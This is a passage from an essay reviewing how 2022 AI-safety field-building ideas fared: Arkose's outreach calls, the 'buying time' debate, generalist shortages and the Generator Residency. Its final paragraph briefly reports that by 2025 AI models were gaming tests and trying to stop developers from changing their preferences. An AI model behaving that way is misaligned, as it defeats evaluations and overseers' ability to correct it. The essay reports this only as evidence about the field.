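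The Hub closed by February 2023, partly because its money from the FTX Future Fund ran out. Gates had planned to mentor new field-builders and take on projects that the community suggested, but this was also a problem because Gates found the hiring and training stressful and preferred the existing projects. Gates planned to return with a narrower organization, probably under the name Arkose.

Arkose came close to what Wasil had described. It found people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences and emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week, of whom 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025 its staff held calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered the risks, research that fitted the person's expertise, and ways to get involved. Arkose could also introduce people to 41 expert advisers.

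Arkose reported that 78% of participants said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but this counts only the 52% who gave feedback right after the call. About 41% of all participants are therefore known to have said yes. The true share is probably higher, since some of the others would presumably have said yes too.

Answers like these can show that people found a call useful, and would probably reveal whether many left annoyed, but not whether anyone changed career or did better research. People tend to be polite right after a friendly conversation, and those who agreed to a call were already more interested than the roughly 98% who didn't respond. Arkose also surveyed people after six months, but it cited privacy when a reader asked about career changes. A stronger test would have offered calls to a random half of those who wanted one and compared what both groups were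 working on a year later.

Arkose carried out Wasil's idea for 18 months but closed in 2025 because it could not raise money. It had applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and received little or no feedback. One of its staff guessed that funders worried about putting senior people off. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

### China and popular writing

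Wasil wanted a Mandarin-speaking group to study AI in China before anyone attempted much outreach. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, has done much of this research. Its *State of AI Safety in China* (2023) surveyed the country's technical research, policy and expert opinion for readers abroad, which is close to the think-tank work Wasil imagined. The group was already active when he posted, so his proposal did not lead to its creation.

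It is less clear whether outreach has brought many Chinese researchers into the field. Gates hoped to adapt the reading survey for China and found people there who were tentatively interested, but the Hub closed before running it. Programs that don't target China may still find some of these researchers. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, gave one grant to a recent philosophy graduate in Beijing and an economist at Princeton who applied together.

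Wasil's ideal for public writing was a rigorous, clear and popular book or blog that was as blunt about extinction as Yudkowsky. The nearest match is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky himself and Soares. It was a *New York Times* bestseller, and its title is blunt about extinction. It is far easier to read than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but less rigorous, because it relies heavily on parables and an imagined scenario.

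Wasil had guessed that a gifted writer working with researchers could produce such a book, but two veterans of the field, Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote one instead. He hoped better introductions would draw people into AI safety, whereas they mainly argue for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The book may suit the general public better than the researchers Gates and Arkose were trying to reach. Participants in the reading survey often complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence instead.

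## Whether technical researchers were what the field most needed

The fellowships, the contest and the calls to researchers were mostly ways of getting more people into technical research. On 5 November 2022, less than two months after posting his list, Wasil argued in a new post that many existing alignment researchers should work on buying time instead. He wrote it with Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen, who had both commented on a draft of the list. The three said that until a few months earlier they had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought that 40–60% of alignment researchers and 20–40% of community-builders should work on buying time. They estimated that roughly 20% of the researchers and 10% of the community-builders were already doing so.

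### What counted as buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez were especially excited about three kinds of work. One was outreach to AI companies and machine-learning researchers. Another was building tests that could show a company its model was dangerous, in a project led by Beth Barnes that later became the evaluation group METR. The third was writing papers that turn abstract safety arguments into experiments, such as Langosco's work on goal misgeneralization. They thought companies would slow down if their leaders and researchers worried about extinction and also had practical steps to take, such as publishing less or delaying a release.

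This category is broad. It includes Langosco's paper, which would normally count as technical research, and outreach to experienced researchers, which was already on Wasil's list. One commenter thought that close to half of the alignment community, including most safety staff at AI companies, was already buying time by this definition. If so, the field was already within the recommended range, and Wasil's change of mind was smaller than the percentages suggest.

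### The four reasons

The first reason was a multiplier effect, because a delay gives every alignment researcher extra time at once. Suppose 100 of 300 researchers spend a year buying time and then return to alignment research. The field loses 100 researcher-years, and a delay of *d* years gains it 300*d*. If all researchers count equally, the plan breaks even with a delay of four months.

Larsen and colleagues' second reason was that researchers differ in how much they contribute. They found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, and they expected ability to matter less in buying time. On this view, people with no real chance of being exceptional researchers should buy time for those who have one. If each of the 100 who switch would have achieved a tenth as much as each of the other 200, the field loses 10 of its 210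 units of research a year, and a delay of about 17 days makes up for the loss.

This only works if the right people switch. Larsen and colleagues thought it fairly easy to tell who is in the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell who within the top 10% will turn out to be exceptional. Identifying the top group is enough for their purpose, as long as everyone in it stays in research.

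Third, they most valued extra time just before someone builds a dangerous system. By then the field should be larger, understand the problem better, and know what kind of system it had to make safe. AI assistants might also make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. But if companies merely publish less and progress slows throughout, most of the time researchers gain comes before they have the assistants or know the final design.

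The fourth reason was side benefits. Worried companies might accept a more expensive but safer design, coordinate with one another, or move some of their own researchers to alignment.

Larsen and colleagues had roughly estimated that each hour a researcher spent on delaying AI would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. For that to be true if every hour counted equally, 100 of 300 researchers would have to delay AI by 6 to 20 months with one year's work. The required delay is shorter if the hours gained are better than the hours lost, but the estimate was still optimistic, and they were already revising it.

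### Could so few people cause a delay?

On the EA Forum, a commenter named Linch doubted that switching from alignment research to buying time made sense. Linch had heard that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI. On a naive estimate, buying time would then be 100 times less efficient than research, so a person would need to be 100 times better at it to justify the switch.

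The same factor appears in the break-even example. If progress depended only on the number of people working on AI, a four-month delay would mean undoing 10,000 person-years of work. Each of the 100 researchers would have to cancel out a year of work by 100 people.

Someone replied that the numbers at the frontier were more like 30 alignment researchers and 3,000 AI researchers. The ratio is still 100 to one, but the other 270 alignment researchers could each try to influence about 11 of the 3,000, which the commenter called a very big "if". Another said that the size of the opposition doesn't favor either kind of work, because it makes both harder. Linch disagreed, arguing that companies would happily adopt a cheap alignment method but have strong reasons to resist a delay. Linch seems right, although someone replied that more AI researchers also means more people who might be persuaded.

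But progress depends on more than headcount, because a few executives can decide to stop publishing or hold back a model. John Wentworth, a judge of the prize contest, made this point in a discussion with Larsen that Wasil moderated. Wentworth thought 80% of the value lay in finding out who makes which decisions and talking to them, and that persuading random employees was worth relatively little. Larsen mostly agreed, but thought informed employees might matter in an emergency, for example if one noticed during training that a model was rapidly becoming superhuman. If Wentworth is right, buying time needs a few well-connected people, which is a reason not to move half the field into it.

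### When outreach backfires

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, considered buying time one of the best things he could do himself. But he thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the post's advice. He worried that a community organized around persuasion would be tempted to exaggerate or lie. He also thought that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. Wentworth gave the example of Elon Musk, who became convinced early on that AI could cause extinction and responded by helping to found OpenAI.

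Larsen and colleagues agreed that clumsy outreach was dangerous and that efforts to "come in and proselytize" would probably fail. They wanted people with good judgment, a strong grasp of the arguments and experienced advisers to do the outreach. They added that some work, such as turning arguments into experiments, requires little beyond technical skill. Habryka was skeptical even of that, because he thought the effort to reach machine-learning researchers had already produced terrible papers that distorted the arguments. Larsen and colleagues' reply is adequate for a careful minority, but the post recommended that about half of all alignment researchers work on buying time, and few of them had experience dealing with companies.

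Another risk was that if the most careful developers paused, a less careful one may catch up. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. A four-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead unless the competitors slowed down too. Larsen thought this risk was the best argument against buying time.

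### Wasil's move into policy

The November post was mainly about AI companies, and its authors acknowledged that they had thought even less about government than about the rest of AI governance. One commenter worried that people would overlook government because they mostly knew it from the news. Wasil went on to work in that area. He has held positions at the Center for AI Safety, the Center for AI Policy and Control AI, and has discussed AI risk with congressional staffers.

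TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Its biography of Wasil lists work on export controls for advanced chips, data center security and competition between the United States and China. It also mentions "grand challenge" competitions for unsolved research questions, which sound much like the contests he proposed in 2022. According to the biography, he moved from mental health research to technology policy and national security after learning about trends in AI. Neither this biography nor the one at Lawfare dates the move or mentions his field-building.

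Wasil evidently took his own argument seriously. But one person's career is weak evidence of what the field needed, especially since he had never been a technical alignment researcher and so gave up no such research by leaving field-building.

### The case for generalists

Policy groups and research organizations both need people who can run programs and deal with outsiders. Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the field was neglecting these people. Clay had finished a selective pre-university fellowship and then spent six months applying to others without success. Of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, Clay knew of only three for non-researchers, and none accepted more than 2% of applicants. Someone at the 94th percentile in research might fail to get a research fellowship, yet be at the 99th percentile in advocacy or government work. Clay also thought employers treated a research fellowship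 as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involved no research.

An experienced hiring manager replied that a researcher with some management experience was a better choice than a professional manager, if those were the only options. The hiring manager had trained researchers to be adequate managers, but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. This is a good reason to promote researchers into some jobs, but it is much less convincing for jobs in event planning or media relations.

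In April 2026 Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programs and supports university groups, made a similar case with more figures. They expected about seven non-research fellowships to train around 300 people that year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in about 20 research fellowships. This difference doesn't by itself show a shortage of non-research staff, because they also estimated that a few hundred people did non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand did research, which is roughly the same ratio.

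Their evidence about vacancies is more persuasive. Research openings often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research openings might attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five with the necessary commitment, competence and knowledge of AI safety. But this evidence is anecdotal, and the shortage depends partly on how much knowledge of AI safety employers demand. Kairos and Constellation accepted that specialists in finance or law might not need it.

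They claimed that generalists were harder to find than researchers, but did not strongly claim that generalists matter more. They also run the program they recommend. Kairos (2026) later announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and credited the funder with substantially shaping its strategy. Coefficient Giving has reported a similar shortage in its own work in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The funder and the program's organizers may well be right, but they aren't independent sources.

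People also disagree about which generalists are missing. Several participants in the research for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas good judgment in management or policy takes years. On this view, the field may already have plenty of keen junior generalists. Kairos and Constellation, however, believe that motivated juniors learn quickly. Both sides could be right about different jobs, since an assistant program manager can learn from a boss and the head of an organization usually can't.

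### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency to train generalists and give them something to show employers. The first cohort ran in Berkeley from June to August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, then worked on their projects alone or in groups, with budgets and experienced mentors. Some could continue for another three months.

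*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the cohort's work. Joe Hajj interviewed more than 10 managers in AI safety and piloted a workshop series for new ones, which could help with the shortage of supervisors. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory that lets organizations share information about applicants who consent. Chanden Climaco was preparing to bring 40 leading competitive debaters to a weekend of talks on AI safety. Most of the projects recruited, trained or matched other people, so their value depends largely on what those people go on to do.

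Kairos has called the first cohort successful but has not published placement figures. The organizers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, which means by August 2027. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two programs that came out of the residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course planned for 15 technical people who want to move into policy. This is a decent early result for 27 people, although neither program has yet been shown to change careers.

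### The three lesser ideas

If the field mainly lacks generalists, Wasil may have ranked his projects in the wrong order. Two of the three ideas that excited him less, the operations organization and the EA Academy, were meant to train generalists.

Of the proposals, the EA Academy has the closest successors. Gen Stream is a one-week residential course in London for about 15 ambitious junior generalists. The Generator Residency is longer and more practical. One mentor in MATS's *Founding and field-building* track expects fellows to spend a week or two choosing a project and the rest of the fellowship carrying it out. All three train people for AI safety rather than for effective altruism in general.

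The proposed operations organization has done worse. No organization seems to train operations staff for the whole field, although GovAI, which researches AI governance, will take operations and program management professionals in one track of its summer 2027 fellowship in London. In the discussion of Clay's argument, a reader suggested placing trainees at different organizations, but noted that bad operations work can hurt an employer, while a beginner's research rarely does much damage. Another reader had heard that organizations were reluctant to take inexperienced people for this reason.

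Part of Wasil's amplification idea already existed when he proposed it. A commenter on his list pointed out that AI Safety Support already offered a free health coach to people in the field. More recently, two Generator residents worked as chiefs of staff. Matt Handzel recruited for an organization that Jeff Alstott was starting, and Eliana Du helped Nicole Ross of Constellation with tasks ranging from email to a CEO search. Their work was closer to that of the full-time assistant the same commenter had preferred than to Wasil's agency for therapists, nutritionists and friends.

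### What later lists asked for

Ryan Kidd of MATS published his own list in 2022. Like Wasil, he wanted more training programs and contests, but he was more cautious about competition. He suggested a London version of MATS, though probably only after the original had fixed its early problems and outgrown one location. More than three years before Kairos and Constellation made their case, he also wrote that existing projects could "urgently absorb" good managers and operations staff.

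Severin Seehrich's January 2023 list collected ideas from a two-week retreat and credited Wasil's and Kidd's lists as its inspiration. FTX had collapsed by then, and several of the new ideas were about money, including help with grant applications and a guide to living cheaply. Seehrich also wanted coordinators who would know what everyone in the field was doing, a job for a generalist.

By July 2025 Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was asking for quite different projects in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*. Only one of the ten, a course for security engineers, is mainly about training people. Hazell also wanted an organization that would look for misbehavior by AI agents in everyday use, a monitor of AI companies' safety practices, a communications consultancy and a plan for spending $10 billion on safety. Much of this would help governments and the public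 put pressure on companies, which is close to what Wasil, Larsen and Jimenez wanted in November 2022.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Hazell was inviting grant applications, not listing field-building projects. He also had better evidence. He noted that worries about misaligned AI had long been mostly theoretical, but that by 2025 models were gaming tests and trying to stop developers from changing the models' preferences. An organization that tracks such behavior would have had much less to track in 2022.
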